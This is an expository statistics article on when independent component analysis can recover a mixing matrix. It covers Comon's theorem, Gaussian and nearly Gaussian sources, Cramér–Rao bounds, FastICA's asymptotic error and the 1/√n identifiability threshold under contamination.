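# How noise, near-Gaussian sources and finite samples weaken the identifiability of independent component analysis

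## What ICA can identify, and what its guarantee leaves out

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a statistical method for recovering signals from recordings that mix them. The standard illustration is a room with two people talking and two microphones. Each microphone picks up a weighted sum of the two voices, with weights that depend on its distance from each person, and the task is to separate the voices without knowing the weights. Researchers have used ICA to remove eye blinks and heartbeats from brain recordings, and to look for common factors behind the weekly cash flow of 40 shops in one retail chain.

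Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, defined ICA as the search for a linear transformation of the data that makes the outputs as independent of each other as possible. He presented it as an extension of principal component analysis (PCA), which rewrites data as a set of uncorrelated variables. Independence is a much stronger property than lack of correlation. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, give the example of a point that is equally likely to be at (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) or (−1, 0). Its coordinates are uncorrelated, but whenever one is non-zero the other must be zero. The difference matters because a data set can be written as a mixture of uncorrelated variables in infinitely many ways. Auddy and Yuan (2023), in *Large Dimensional Independent Component Analysis*, note that requiring the variables to be independent leaves essentially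 one way, provided that at most one of them is Gaussian.

### The model and its ambiguities

In matrix form, the model is x = As, where s is a vector of d hidden signals, called sources, and x is the vector of d measurements. The sources are independent of each other, and the mixing matrix A is an unknown, invertible d × d matrix. An analyst sees only n samples of x. Column j of A is the direction in which source j moves the data. ICA tries to recover these columns, and inverting A then gives the sources.

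Hyvärinen and Oja work through a case with two sources, each uniform between −√3 and √3, so that both have mean zero and variance one. The mixtures are

x₁ = 2s₁ + 3s₂
x₂ = 2s₁ + s₂

In a scatter plot, the sources fill a square and the mixtures fill a parallelogram whose edges run along (2, 2) and (3, 1), the two columns of A. In this example, one could therefore read the mixing matrix off the plot. This works only for exactly uniform sources, so it is not a practical general method, but it shows that the shape of the data cloud contains information about A beyond the correlations.

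No method can recover the scale, sign or order of the sources from x alone. Doubling a source and halving its column of A leaves x unchanged, so the scale is arbitrary, and the usual convention is to give every source variance one. The sign is still undetermined, since s₁ and −s₁ have the same variance, and nothing in the data marks one source as the first. With d sources, this leaves d! × 2ᵈ equivalent answers, or eight when d = 2. They differ only in labelling, which matters little except that it makes two fits awkward to compare. Statisticians therefore call A identifiable when the exact distribution of x determines it up to order, sign and scale.

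### Whitening, and why Gaussian sources defeat the method

With unit-variance sources, the covariance matrix of x equals AAᵀ, where A is the mixing matrix. In the example, the variances are 13 and 5 and the covariance is 7, which gives three known numbers for four unknown weights. Most ICA algorithms first use this information to whiten the data, applying a linear transformation that turns the covariance matrix into the identity. The whitened data follow the same model with a new mixing matrix Ã. Because ÃÃᵀ must equal the identity, Ã is orthogonal, which means it is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. This leaves d(d − 1)/2 of the original d² unknowns (Forré, 2026, *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*). For two sources, the only remaining unknown is an angle. On the scatter plot, whitening turns the parallelogram back into a square, tilted by that angle.

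A square has corners, and they give the tilt away. Gaussian sources have none. The joint density of two independent standard Gaussians is proportional to exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin, so the cloud is round and looks the same after every rotation. In symbols, if Q is a rotation then Qs has the same distribution as s, and As = (AQᵀ)(Qs). The matrices A and AQᵀ therefore fit equally well, however many samples the analyst collects. For the numbers above, one such rival is

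x₁ = 3.61s₁
x₂ = 1.94s₁ + 1.11s₂

If the sources are Gaussian, a different mixing matrix can produce exactly the same distribution of data as the original, even though it describes a different room, where the first microphone picks up only one of the speakers.

Identifiability matters in causal inference. *Quantifying identifiability in independent component analysis* (Sokol, Maathuis and Falkeborg, 2014) considers two variables, x₁ and x₂, where one may influence the other and each has its own independent disturbance. Each direction of influence corresponds to an ICA model whose mixing matrix is lower triangular if x₁ is the cause and upper triangular if x₂ is. When both disturbances are Gaussian, either direction can reproduce any covariance matrix, so the correct one cannot be determined from the data. When at most one is Gaussian, the mixing matrix is identifiable, and so is the direction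 of causation.

When two of many sources are Gaussian, ICA cannot identify the two columns of A that belong to them. Wang and Seigal (2026) show this in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* by combining the two Gaussian sources into two new ones that are uncorrelated and jointly Gaussian, and therefore independent. They then adjust only the two matching columns of A, which keeps the distribution of x the same. In the square model, the columns that belong to non-Gaussian sources remain identifiable, which follows from a column-by-column uniqueness theorem that Forré proves.

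### Comon's theorem

Comon proved that if A is square and invertible and the sources are independent and non-constant, then A is identifiable if and only if at most one source is Gaussian. Suppose that at most one component of s is Gaussian and that x = As = Bt, where t also has independent, non-constant components. Then B is A with its columns reordered and rescaled. If all sources have variance one, the columns can differ only in order and sign. A single Gaussian source is allowed because whitening makes the d source directions perpendicular, so the other d − 1 directions determine the Gaussian one.

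### Measuring the distance from a Gaussian

Non-Gaussian distributions vary widely in shape. Skewness, the third moment of a variable with mean zero and variance one, measures lopsidedness. It is 0 for every symmetric distribution and 2 for an exponential one, such as the waiting time for a radioactive decay. Excess kurtosis, written κ₄, is the fourth moment of such a variable minus 3. A Gaussian has κ₄ = 0, a Laplace source (sharply peaked, with long tails) has 3 and a uniform source has −1.2. The lowest possible value is −2, for a variable that is −1 or 1 with equal probability. There is no upper limit, and signals that are mostly silent reach very high values. For example, a source that is zero 99% of the time, and otherwise takes one of two opposite values with equal probability, has κ₄ = 97.

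Forré uses the same family of three-valued sources to show that zero kurtosis does not make a source Gaussian. If the source is active a third of the time, κ₄ is exactly 0. Comon's theorem covers such a source, since it requires only that the distribution not be Gaussian. A method that relies on kurtosis alone cannot separate the sources if they all have zero kurtosis.

Nonzero kurtosis offers a way to find the sources because mixing shrinks it toward zero. For a weighted sum of independent unit-variance sources whose squared weights add up to one, the kurtosis κ₄ is the sum of wⱼ⁴κ₄(sⱼ), where wⱼ is the weight on source j. An equal blend of two uniform sources has κ₄ = −0.6, half the value of either source. The combination with the largest |κ₄| is always a single source, so one can undo a mixture by rotating the projection direction until the result is as non-Gaussian as possible.

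Errors in that direction cause interference, the share of one source that leaks into the estimate of another. If the estimated tilt in the two-source example is off by 5 degrees, the estimate of s₁ is 0.996s₁ + 0.087s₂ (up to the sign of the second term), an interference of 0.087. Gaussian noise, such as microphone hiss, adds a random term g to the model, x = As + g, and makes the signals' distributions closer to Gaussian. Adding noise with a variance of 0.25 to a unit-variance Laplace source lowers the signal's excess kurtosis from 3 to 1.92.

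### FastICA

The most widely used algorithm, FastICA, searches whitened data x for the unit vector w whose projection wᵀx is least Gaussian. It measures this by the squared difference between the average of G(wᵀx) and the average of G for a standard Gaussian, where G is a fixed contrast function. *A convergence and asymptotic analysis of the generalized symmetric FastICA algorithm* (2014) lists the popular choices: u⁴/4 (which amounts to kurtosis), −exp(−u²/2) and log cosh u. The last two grow more slowly than a fourth power, so a few outliers distort them less. Each step replaces w with E[x g(wᵀx)] − E[g′(wᵀx)]w, where g is the derivative of G and g′ is the derivative of g, then rescales it to length one. The algorithm repeats this until the direction stops changing. In practice, sample averages replace the expectations E. To find several sources, the algorithm either extracts them one by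 one, keeping each new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones, or updates all the vectors together and makes them perpendicular after every step.

### Why the guarantee is only qualitative

With the kurtosis contrast, each step replaces the weight wⱼ on source j with κ₄(sⱼ)wⱼ³ and then rescales the weights. Suppose two sources have the same kurtosis and the search starts with weights of 0.8 and 0.6. Cubing shrinks the smaller weight relative to the larger one, so after rescaling it drops to 0.39, then 0.07, then 0.0004. The rescaling cancels the common factor κ₄, so with exact expectations the algorithm separates two sources with κ₄ = 0.01 as fast as two with κ₄ = 3.

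In a finite sample, the cancellation is only approximate. The measured excess kurtosis of a Gaussian variable differs from zero by roughly √(24/n), which is about 0.05 for 10,000 samples, or five times the signal from a source with κ₄ = 0.01. FastICA may well still converge, but to a direction that depends more on sampling error than on the sources. Even reducing the error to the size of the signal would take about 240,000 samples.

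Comon's theorem applies to the first of these situations, and Wang and Seigal explicitly assume access to the full distribution of x. Under that assumption, a source that behaves like a Gaussian 999 times in a thousand still counts as non-Gaussian, and its column of the mixing matrix is as identifiable as any other. Sokol and colleagues accept that the theorem holds for any fixed non-Gaussian source, but ask how large the sample size n must be to compensate for a source's closeness to a Gaussian. The theorem can't be used to answer that question because it doesn't include sample size.

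Anyone relying on a fit therefore has to find out how non-Gaussian the sources are, because this limits how small the interference can get at a given n, and how much noise the data contain. Hyvärinen and Oja leave noise out of their basic model on the grounds that the noise-free problem is hard enough and seems to suffice for many applications. That is reasonable for an introduction, but noise with unknown covariance also disrupts the whitening needed to reduce the problem to a rotation.

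Whether n samples are enough also depends on the number of dimensions, d. Two sources leave one angle to estimate, and 768 sources leave 294,528. Auddy and Yuan note that most of the earlier theory holds d fixed while n grows, and they attribute much of ICA's disappointing performance in modern applications to the neglected role of d. If there are more sources than dimensions, the mixing matrix A has no inverse. Wang and Seigal show that A can still be identifiable under further conditions, but the sources can no longer be recovered.

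Finally, two runs of FastICA on the same data may give different results, because the algorithm usually starts from a random vector and the kurtosis measured in a sample can have many more local peaks and troughs than there are sources. FastICA also returns directions when the data are not a mixture of independent sources, in which case the output is only a set of projections that look non-Gaussian. Failure to converge can mislead too. *ICA Lens* (2026), which applies FastICA to the activations of language models (the vectors of numbers inside the network at one layer and one token), reports that a plain run can reject a whole layer even though most of its directions have already settled. The user therefore has to check which directions recur when the starting point or the sample changes.

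## Computing the smallest possible error from how non-Gaussian the sources are

The closer a source is to Gaussian, the less n samples reveal about the mixing matrix. Statisticians measure this with Fisher information, which describes how sharply the probability of the data changes when a parameter changes. If a small error in the parameter makes the observed data much less probable, the data determine the parameter well. The Cramér–Rao bound states that the variance of an unbiased estimator (one that is right on average) cannot be lower than the corresponding diagonal entry of the inverse Fisher information matrix. This limit applies to every unbiased estimator, so it reflects the difficulty of the problem rather than the weaknesses of a particular method.

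### The score function and source information

Let a source s have density p, mean zero and variance one. Its score function is ψ(s) = −p′(s)/p(s), the rate at which the logarithm of the density falls as s increases. A standard Gaussian has ψ(s) = s. A Laplace source has a density proportional to exp(−√2|s|), so its score is √2 when s is positive and −√2 when s is negative. The source information J = E[ψ(s)²] is the mean square of the score. It equals 1 for the Gaussian and 2 for the Laplace source.

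J is at least 1 for every source with unit variance. *Cramér-Rao Lower Bound for Independent Component Analysis* (Koldovský and Tichavský, 2004) gives a short proof. If s p(s) vanishes at both ends, integration by parts shows that the integral of s p′(s) is −1, so E[sψ(s)] = 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (E[sψ(s)])² is at most E[s²]E[ψ(s)²], which equals J because E[s²] = 1. Equality holds only if ψ(s) is proportional to s, which is true only for a Gaussian density.

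Expanding the square also gives J − 1 = E[(ψ(s) − s)²], so J − 1 is the mean squared difference between the source's score and the score of a Gaussian. Bobkov, Chistyakov and Götze (2012), in *Fisher information and the central limit theorem*, call J − 1 the relative Fisher information. They note that it is a strong measure of non-Gaussianity, because half of it is always at least as large as the relative entropy, a more familiar measure of the distance between two distributions.

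### From information to a bound

The error to be bounded is the interference εₖₗ, the amount of source l that leaks into the estimate of source k. Koldovský and Tichavský show that its bound does not depend on the mixing matrix A, so the calculation can assume that A is the identity and the data are the sources themselves. A nearly correct unmixing matrix then has the form I + ε, and its kth output is sₖ plus a small amount εₖₗ of every other source l.

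The log-likelihood of one sample is the logarithm of |det(I + ε)| plus the sum of the log-densities of the outputs. Its derivative with respect to εₖₗ, taken at ε = 0, is −ψₖ(sₖ)sₗ, because a small off-diagonal entry does not change the determinant to first order. The Fisher information matrix consists of the means of all products of such derivatives. Since the sources are independent, these means factor:

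- The mean square of the derivative for εₖₗ is E[ψₖ(sₖ)²]E[sₗ²] = Jₖ.
- The product of the derivatives for εₖₗ and εₗₖ has mean E[sₖψₖ(sₖ)]E[sₗψₗ(sₗ)] = 1.
- Every other product involving εₖₗ has mean zero, because it contains the mean of a source or of a score as a factor, and both are zero.

The large matrix therefore splits into a separate 2 × 2 block for each pair of sources. For n samples, with a semicolon between the rows, the block is

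F = n [Jₖ, 1; 1, Jₗ]

Anderson, Fu and colleagues (2013), in *Independent Vector Analysis*, reach the same block as a special case of a theory that covers several data sets at once. To invert it, one swaps the diagonal entries, changes the sign of the other two and divides by the determinant. The first diagonal entry of the inverse is the bound:

Var(εₖₗ) ≥ Jₗ / (n(JₖJₗ − 1))

This calculation assumes that the source densities are known, which they rarely are. For large n, however, the smallest possible error is the same to first order whether the densities are known or estimated together with the mixing matrix. This is because a change in the density of source j alters the log-likelihood by a function of sⱼ alone, and any such function is uncorrelated with ψₖ(sₖ)sₗ.

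### Which pairs of sources are hard to separate

If both sources are Gaussian, JₖJₗ − 1 is zero and the bound is infinite. All four entries of the block are then equal, so the data contain no information about a change in which εₖₗ = −εₗₖ. Such a change is a small rotation of the two sources, which leaves the distribution of the data unchanged.

A single Gaussian source causes no such failure. For a Laplace source k and a Gaussian source l, the lower bound is 1/n for the Gaussian source's leak into the Laplace estimate and 2/n for the Laplace source's leak into the Gaussian estimate. For two Laplace sources, both bounds are 2/(3n). With 10,000 samples, the standard deviation of the interference between two Laplace sources is therefore at least 0.008, which corresponds to a directional error of about half a degree.

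A nearly Gaussian source is therefore hard to separate only from other nearly Gaussian sources. For a source with J = 1.015, which is close to Gaussian, the lower bound on the variance of the interference is 33.6/n when the other source has the same J, but only 1.9/n when the other source is Laplace. A data set with one nearly Gaussian source is thus much easier to separate than a data set full of them.

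The derivation also assumes that the n samples are independent. Anderson and colleagues treat dependent samples, such as successive moments of a recording. Two Gaussian sources can then be separated unless their correlations over time are proportional. Suppose that one Gaussian source has a correlation of 0.5 between successive values, decaying geometrically at longer lags, and that the other is white noise. The diagonal entries of the block become 1.67 and 1 instead of 1 and 1, and the bound on the white noise's leak into the correlated source is 1.5/n. Only algorithms that use the order of the samples benefit. FastICA does not use the order, so shuffling the samples doesn't change its answer.

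### Sources close to a Gaussian

Few analysts know J for their sources, but skewness and kurtosis are easy to estimate. Near the Gaussian the two are enough. Let φ be the standard Gaussian density and γ the skewness. A density that differs only slightly from φ has the approximate form

p(s) ≈ φ(s)[1 + (γ/6)(s³ − 3s) + (κ₄/24)(s⁴ − 6s² + 3)]

Taking the logarithm and differentiating gives

ψ(s) ≈ s − (γ/2)(s² − 1) − (κ₄/6)(s³ − 3s)

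For a Gaussian variable, s² − 1 and s³ − 3s are uncorrelated and have mean squares of 2 and 6. The mean squared gap between ψ(s) and s is therefore

J − 1 ≈ γ²/2 + κ₄²/6

Bobkov and colleagues prove the two parts of this formula for sums. They add r independent copies of a variable and divide by √r, which divides the skewness by √r and the kurtosis by r. As r grows, J − 1 approaches half the squared skewness of the sum, or a sixth of its squared kurtosis if the variable has no skewness. The second result requires six finite moments, and both require the sum's J to be finite for some r. If skewness and kurtosis are both zero, the leading term comes from the next non-zero cumulant. If that is the fifth, the term is its square divided by 24.

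For two sources with the same J slightly above 1, the bound is close to 1/(2n(J − 1)). If they are also symmetric, this becomes

Var(εₖₗ) ≥ about 3/(nκ₄²)

Halving the excess kurtosis of the sources therefore quadruples the number of samples needed for the same error. Skewness lowers the bound more than excess kurtosis of the same size. Two sources with a skewness of 0.3 and no excess kurtosis have a bound of about 11/n, compared with 33/n for two symmetric sources with an excess kurtosis of 0.3.

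The approximation gets worse as sources become less Gaussian, and it can be too high or too low. For a Laplace source, it gives J − 1 = 1.5, but the true value is 1. A Student's t distribution with 24 degrees of freedom looks almost exactly like a Gaussian and has κ₄ = 0.3. The approximation gives J − 1 = 0.015, but the exact value is 0.0101, which raises the bound for two such sources from about 33/n to about 50/n. The approximation is too low for the beta(3,3) distribution, a bounded example from Bobkov and colleagues with density 30x²(1 − x)² between 0 and 1. Rescaled to variance one, this distribution has κ₄ = −0.67, so the approximation gives J − 1 = 0.07. The true value is 0.43, because the score grows very large near the two ends.

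### A worked example with 768 sources

With many sources, each estimate picks up a little interference from all the other sources. Suppose there are 768 sources and an analyst wants the total interference power in each estimate, the sum of the 767 squared leaks, to average no more than 0.01. An average of 0.01 corresponds to a signal-to-interference ratio of 20 decibels.

If all the sources are Laplace, the total is at least 767 × 0.67/n, which falls to 0.01 at about 51,000 samples. If all are symmetric with κ₄ = 0.3, the total is at least 767 × 33.3/n, which falls to 0.01 at about 2.6 million samples. For the t distribution with the same kurtosis, the figure is 3.8 million. With ten sources at J = 1.015 and 758 Laplace sources, each of the ten would need only about 180,000 samples, because most of the other sources are easy to tell apart from it.

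These calculations assume a large n and a fixed dimension. They add up the errors of 767 pairs as if the bound were already accurate for each pair, and they omit the difficulties that arise when the dimension grows with the sample. They also hold the kurtosis fixed as n increases, which makes them a poor guide for sources so close to Gaussian that the bound exceeds 1 at the available sample size. The figures are best read as minimum requirements. In the Laplace case, an unbiased method needs more than 20,000 samples, and even 51,000 may not be enough.

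### What FastICA attains

One-unit FastICA extracts the directions one by one, and symmetric FastICA updates them all together. Wei (2015), in *An Overview of the Asymptotic Performance*, lists the large-sample variances of both. For the first source that the one-unit version extracts, the interference from any other source has variance V/n, where

V = (Var[g(s)] − E[s g(s)]²) / (E[g′(s)] − E[s g(s)])²

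and g is the derivative of the contrast function. The numerator is the part of the variance of g(s) that a linear function of s cannot explain, and it acts as noise. The denominator is the signal. For a Gaussian source the two terms in it are equal whatever g is, so the signal disappears and V is infinite.

Miettinen, Taskinen and colleagues (2014), in *Fourth Moments and Independent Component Analysis*, work out the kurtosis contrast, for which g(s) = s³ up to a constant. The formula becomes

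V = (Var[s³] − (κ₄ + 3)²) / κ₄²

When the sources are nearly Gaussian, Var[s³] is close to 15, so the numerator is close to 15 − 9 = 6 and the interference has a variance of about 6/(nκ₄²). This is twice the Cramér–Rao bound for two sources with the same distribution.

The symmetric version removes the factor of two. After whitening, only one angle remains to be estimated for a pair of sources, and each source provides its own estimate of it. A one-unit search for source k uses only the non-Gaussianity of source k. The symmetric version averages the two estimates, which halves the variance to 3/(nκ₄²) because their errors are almost uncorrelated near the Gaussian. Symmetric FastICA with the kurtosis contrast therefore comes close to the limit for nearly Gaussian, symmetric sources of equal kurtosis. For the t distribution above, its variance is 52/n and the exact bound is 50/n.

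When the kurtoses differ, a plain average is no longer the best combination. *The squared symmetric FastICA estimator* (Miettinen, Nordhausen and colleagues, 2015) studies a version that maximises the sum of the squared contrasts instead of the sum of their absolute values, which gives more weight to the source that is further from Gaussian. For two nearly Gaussian, symmetric sources k and l, the estimating equations with the kurtosis contrast lead to a variance of about 6/(n(κ₄(sₖ)² + κ₄(sₗ)²)), which again equals the bound. With kurtoses of 0.6 and 0.2, this is 15/n, compared with 18.75/n for the ordinary symmetric version. The paper finds the squared version more accurate than the other two for a wide variety of sources.

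If the one-unit version is used to find all the sources in turn, their order matters, because each new direction must be perpendicular to the earlier ones and so inherits their errors. By the formulas of Miettinen, Taskinen and colleagues, the interference from an earlier source l in a later estimate has variance (Vₗ + 1)/n, where Vₗ is the figure for source l. Extracting a nearly Gaussian source first therefore makes every later estimate less accurate.

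For sources far from Gaussian, the choice of contrast matters more than the choice of version. The table lists the figures for Laplace sources and the sample sizes the 768-source example would require.

| Method | Interference variance, multiplied by n | Samples for a total power of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Cramér–Rao bound | 0.67 | 51,000 |
| Symmetric, log cosh contrast | 1.26 | 96,000 |
| One-unit, log cosh contrast | 2.0 | 155,000 |
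| Symmetric, kurtosis contrast | 3.25 | 249,000 |
| One-unit, kurtosis contrast | 6.0 | 460,000 |

Kurtosis does badly here because the sixth moment of a Laplace source is 90, six times that of a Gaussian, and a few large values dominate the average of s³ times another source. The best choice for g is the score function. *Performance Analysis of the FastICA Algorithm and Cramér–Rao Bounds* (Tichavský, Koldovský and Oja, 2006) shows that with this choice and identically distributed sources, symmetric FastICA approaches the bound as J falls towards 1, while one-unit FastICA approaches it as J grows. However, the score of a Laplace source jumps at zero, and FastICA does not converge with a discontinuous g. A smooth substitute is tanh, the derivative of log cosh.

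### How well the formulas hold in simulations

Tichavský and colleagues tested their variance formulas on generalised Gaussian sources, whose density is proportional to exp(−|cs|ᵃ) for a constant c. Setting a to 1 gives a Laplace source and 2 gives a Gaussian, and the density approaches a uniform one as a grows. In the first experiment, they mixed four such sources with a random matrix, drew 5,000 samples and repeated this 100 times for each exponent. Among the three standard contrasts, kurtosis was the most accurate for sources flatter than a Gaussian, and −exp(−u²/2) was the most accurate for spikier ones. Kurtosis gave erratic results for very spiky sources because averages of high powers converge slowly.

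The second experiment used one Gaussian source, one Laplace source and one source whose exponent, a, varied. At a = 2 the mixture contained two Gaussians, and the theory predicted failure. Predicted and measured interference agreed very well. The experiment also tested a hybrid that starts from the symmetric solution, estimates the variance formulas from the extracted sources, and switches to a one-unit search wherever the formula predicts a smaller error. The hybrid beat the symmetric version whenever the one-unit variance was lower. A third experiment, with 1,000 samples, compared FastICA with two slower methods, RADICAL and NPICA, whose developers had claimed higher accuracy. Results were stable for symmetric FastICA but not for NPICA.

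All the variance formulas describe the error around a correct solution, so they don't cover runs that end elsewhere. Tichavský and colleagues found that typically between 1 and 100 of 10,000 runs from random starting points stopped at a false solution. In those runs, two outputs were close to the sum and the difference of two sources, halfway between the two correct orderings. Replacing each suspicious pair of outputs with its sum and difference, and keeping whichever pair is less Gaussian, removed the failures in tests with two to five uniform sources, except for some at the shortest length, 200 samples.

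A more basic requirement is that the correct directions maximise the contrast. Miettinen, Nordhausen and colleagues note that this always holds for kurtosis when at most one source has zero kurtosis, but not always for log cosh or −exp(−u²/2). They construct two sources, each a mixture of four Gaussians, for which −exp(−u²/2) fails, though they regard such cases as rare and artificial. In *On asymptotics of ICA estimators and their performance indices*, Ilmonen, Nordhausen and colleagues (2012) prove that the errors of one-by-one extraction become Gaussian as n grows, and report severe faults in earlier attempted proofs.

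### Skewed sources and a corrected formula

The symmetric formula of Tichavský and colleagues is correct if every source has a symmetric distribution, but generally wrong for skewed sources. The error arises because the 2006 derivation does not fully account for the algorithm's first step, which subtracts the sample mean from the data.

*A convergence and asymptotic analysis of the generalized symmetric FastICA algorithm*, also by Wei, supplies the missing term. Write αₖ for E[g′(sₖ)] − E[sₖg(sₖ)] and ηₖ for E[g(sₖ)]. The correct variance is lower than the 2006 value by

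(ηₖ² + ηₗ²) / (n(|αₖ| + |αₗ|)²)

For a symmetric source and the usual contrasts, η is zero and the correction disappears. When η is not zero, subtracting the sample mean gives a more accurate unmixing matrix than subtracting the true mean. The algorithm relies on averages of g(sₖ)sₗ, and if g(sₖ) has a non-zero mean ηₖ, each average includes ηₖ times the sample mean of sₗ. That sample mean varies by chance and has nothing to do with the mixing matrix. Centring the data on their own mean sets it to zero.

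Wei checked this with three skewed, two-peaked sources, running FastICA 5,000 times on 10,000 samples with each type of centring. The spread of the errors matched the corrected formula when the data were centred with the sample mean, and the 2006 formula when they were centred with the true mean. The size of the correction depends on the sources. For two exponential sources and the kurtosis contrast, it lowers the variance only from 2.81/n to 2.75/n.

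The flaw also cast doubt on earlier work that had used the 2006 formula to argue that a generalised symmetric FastICA, with a different g for each source, can reach the Cramér–Rao bound. Wei shows that this conclusion still holds. To estimate source k as well as possible, one uses its own score ψₖ for that source and ψⱼ/Jⱼ for every other source j. A score function always has mean zero, so every η vanishes, the two formulas agree and the variance equals Jₗ/(n(JₖJₗ − 1)). In practice the scores are unknown, so the analyst first runs an ordinary version, such as symmetric FastICA with tanh, then estimates each score from the extracted sources and runs the algorithm again with these estimates. The resulting variance is close to the bound but does not quite reach it.

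### Sources for which the bound does not exist

A uniform source has no finite J because its density drops from a constant to zero at the edges, so the derivation above does not apply. Still, as J grows without limit in the formula, the bound falls towards zero, which correctly suggests that such sources are easier to separate than the 1/n rule implies.

The reason is that the parallelogram has sharp sides parallel to the columns of the mixing matrix. Among n samples, the distance from a side to the closest samples is proportional to 1/n, so a method that locates the sides can estimate their directions with an error of order 1/n. The error of an average shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. With 10,000 samples, the two errors are roughly 0.0001 and 0.01.

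Even FastICA can exploit this in part. Tichavský and colleagues consider g(s) = sᵐ, which gives more weight to the samples near the edges as m grows. For a uniform source and an odd power m, the one-unit formula gives a variance of 3/((2m + 1)n). This is about 0.43/n for the kurtosis contrast (m = 3) and 0.16/n for m = 9. Since raising m makes the constant 3/(2m + 1) as small as one likes, no positive constant divided by n can be a lower bound on the variance.

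Bobkov and colleagues prove that J is infinite if the density meets zero at an angle, like the corner of a triangle, but it can be finite if the curve flattens out first. The beta(3,3) density flattens out at both ends of its range, and its J is 1.43. Tichavský and colleagues attribute the missing bound to the sources' limited range, but this example shows that a limited range is not enough.

At the other extreme are very spiky sources, such as those in the generalised Gaussian family with exponent a of 1/2 or less, for which J is infinite. The density has such a sharp peak at the centre that the mean square of the score diverges. The tails do not cause this, although Tichavský and colleagues describe these distributions as long-tailed. The position of the peak serves the same purpose as the edge of a uniform source. An extreme case is a source that is exactly zero most of the time. With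 two such sources and no noise, every sample in which only one is active lies exactly on a line along that source's column of A. Several samples on the same line determine the column exactly, however few samples there are in total.

A sharp edge or peak in the source density improves a method's accuracy only if the method's contrast is sensitive to it. For a generalised Gaussian source with a = 1/2, κ₄ is 22.2, more than seven times the value for a Laplace source, and J is infinite. Yet the one-unit variance with the kurtosis contrast is still 6.0/n, almost the same as for the Laplace source, because the larger sixth moment cancels the gain from the larger kurtosis. Even a little Gaussian noise also removes the advantage, because it rounds off every edge and peak.

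## Judging when sources are too close to Gaussian for the sample at hand

The Cramér–Rao bound describes the case where the sources stay fixed as the sample size n grows. But an analyst has one data set and needs to know whether its sources are far enough from Gaussian for its size. Sokol and colleagues address this by letting the sources move closer to Gaussian as n grows, and working out how fast they can do so before the mixing matrix can no longer be identified from the data.

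### A threshold at 1/√n

In the model used by Sokol and colleagues, all d sources follow the same distribution. Each value comes from a Gaussian with probability 1 − β and from another mean-zero distribution, the contamination, with probability β. They compare two mixing matrices, A and B, that give the data the same covariance but differ by more than the order and sign of their columns. A and B produce the same data distribution when β is zero, but Comon's theorem implies that the distributions differ for any β, however small, that makes the sources non-Gaussian.

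How different are the two distributions? Sokol and colleagues compare cumulative distribution functions, which give the probability that every measurement falls at or below a chosen set of values. With A, this function is a polynomial in β. The term without β describes purely Gaussian sources, so it is the same for B. The term proportional to β is a sum of d parts, each with one contaminated source and all the others Gaussian. Let Δ be the largest gap between the cumulative distribution functions of the contamination and of the Gaussian. Each part then moves the function by at most 2βΔ. The factor 2 arises because, once the other sources are fixed, the contaminated source must fall in an interval, whose probability is a difference between two cumulative values. Adding up d parts for each of the two matrices gives, for small β,

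largest gap between A and B ≤ about 4dβΔ

An analyst sees only the sample's cumulative distribution, which differs from the true one by an amount of order 1/√n. If β shrinks faster than 1/√n, the gap between the distributions implied by A and B falls below this sampling error. Sokol and colleagues prove that, in the limit, the sample is then as close to B's distribution as to A's, even though the two differ at every n.

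By contrast, they also prove that when β = n^(−ρ) with ρ below 1/2, the distance from the sample to the wrong distribution, in units of 1/√n, grows without limit. The proof requires the terms proportional to β to differ between A and B, and the paper leaves open which pairs of matrices meet this condition. When β is exactly proportional to 1/√n, the theorem gives only upper and lower bounds on the probabilities, although the paper's discussion counts this case as a failure too.

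Sokol and colleagues simulated two variables with a correlation of 0.4, using standard Gaussian sources with exponential contamination at level β = n^(−ρ), where n is the sample size. They drew 1,000 data sets per setting and recorded how often the distance to the distribution implied by the wrong causal direction exceeded 1/√n. The results matched the theory for ρ = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, but were unclear between 0.3 and 0.5, even with 50,000 samples. They attribute this to slow convergence. If the true distance is Kβ and ρ is below 1/2, it exceeds c/√n only when n is larger than (c/K)^(1/(1/2 − ρ)). With c/K = 10, that requires more than 10,000 samples for ρ = 0.25 and more than 10 billion for ρ = 0.4.

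The error law for nearly Gaussian sources gives the same threshold. If the contamination has variance one and excess kurtosis κ, each source has κ₄ = βκ. For symmetric sources, the interference then has variance of about 3/(nβ²κ²), which is small only if β is much larger than 1/√n.

### Rare large values can escape the threshold

Sokol and colleagues conclude that their results "indicate" that consistent estimation of A is impossible below the threshold. This goes further than their theorem, which compares distributions only by their cumulative distribution functions. Rare large values barely affect these functions. If one sample in 10,000 moves from 2 to 30, no cumulative probability changes by more than 0.0001, but statistics such as the fourth moment change a great deal.

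Suppose there are two sources, a million samples and β = 0.0001, a tenth of 1/√n. Let the contamination be a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10. Then Δ is 0.40 and the gap between A and B is at most about 0.0003. This is well below the sampling error of roughly 0.001, so A and B are indistinguishable by the cumulative measure.

But each source has about 100 contaminated values, and its excess kurtosis is 2.9, almost that of a Laplace source. About 55 of the 100 values exceed 6 in absolute value. A million pairs of standard Gaussians would almost never include a point that far from the origin, so these samples stand out. Two sources rarely take contaminated values at the same time, so each outlying point lies close to the line along a column of A. A line fitted through the 55 points has a directional error of about 0.01 radians (0.6 degrees).

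FastICA can use these points too. Its large-sample variance formula gives an interference of about 0.009 for the symmetric version with the kurtosis contrast, and roughly 0.02 with the log cosh contrast. Log cosh is more accurate for Laplace sources, but it does worse here because it gives less weight to the samples that carry the information. The law 3/(nκ₄²) gives 0.0006, which is far too low because the law holds only when the whole distribution is close to Gaussian. The estimate depends on some 200 samples in a million, so a similar number of recording errors could spoil it.

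The threshold does bind for milder contamination. Let q be the density of the contamination, φ that of the standard Gaussian, and h = q/φ − 1. The chi-square distance χ² is the mean of h² under the Gaussian. A contaminated source has density φ(1 + βh), and because h has mean zero, the mean of (1 + βh)² is 1 + β²χ². For n samples of d independent sources, these factors multiply to (1 + β²χ²)ⁿᵈ, which is at most exp(ndβ²χ²). This number controls how far the whole data set is from a Gaussian one with the same covariance AAᵀ, and the same holds for B. By a standard inequality, any method that has to choose between A and B, with each equally likely beforehand, is right with probability at most

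½ + ½√(exp(ndβ²χ²) − 1)

If χ² is finite and β shrinks faster than 1/√n, this falls to one half, the success rate of a coin toss. Unlike the limit theorem, the inequality holds at a given n, which partly resolves a question that Sokol and colleagues leave open.

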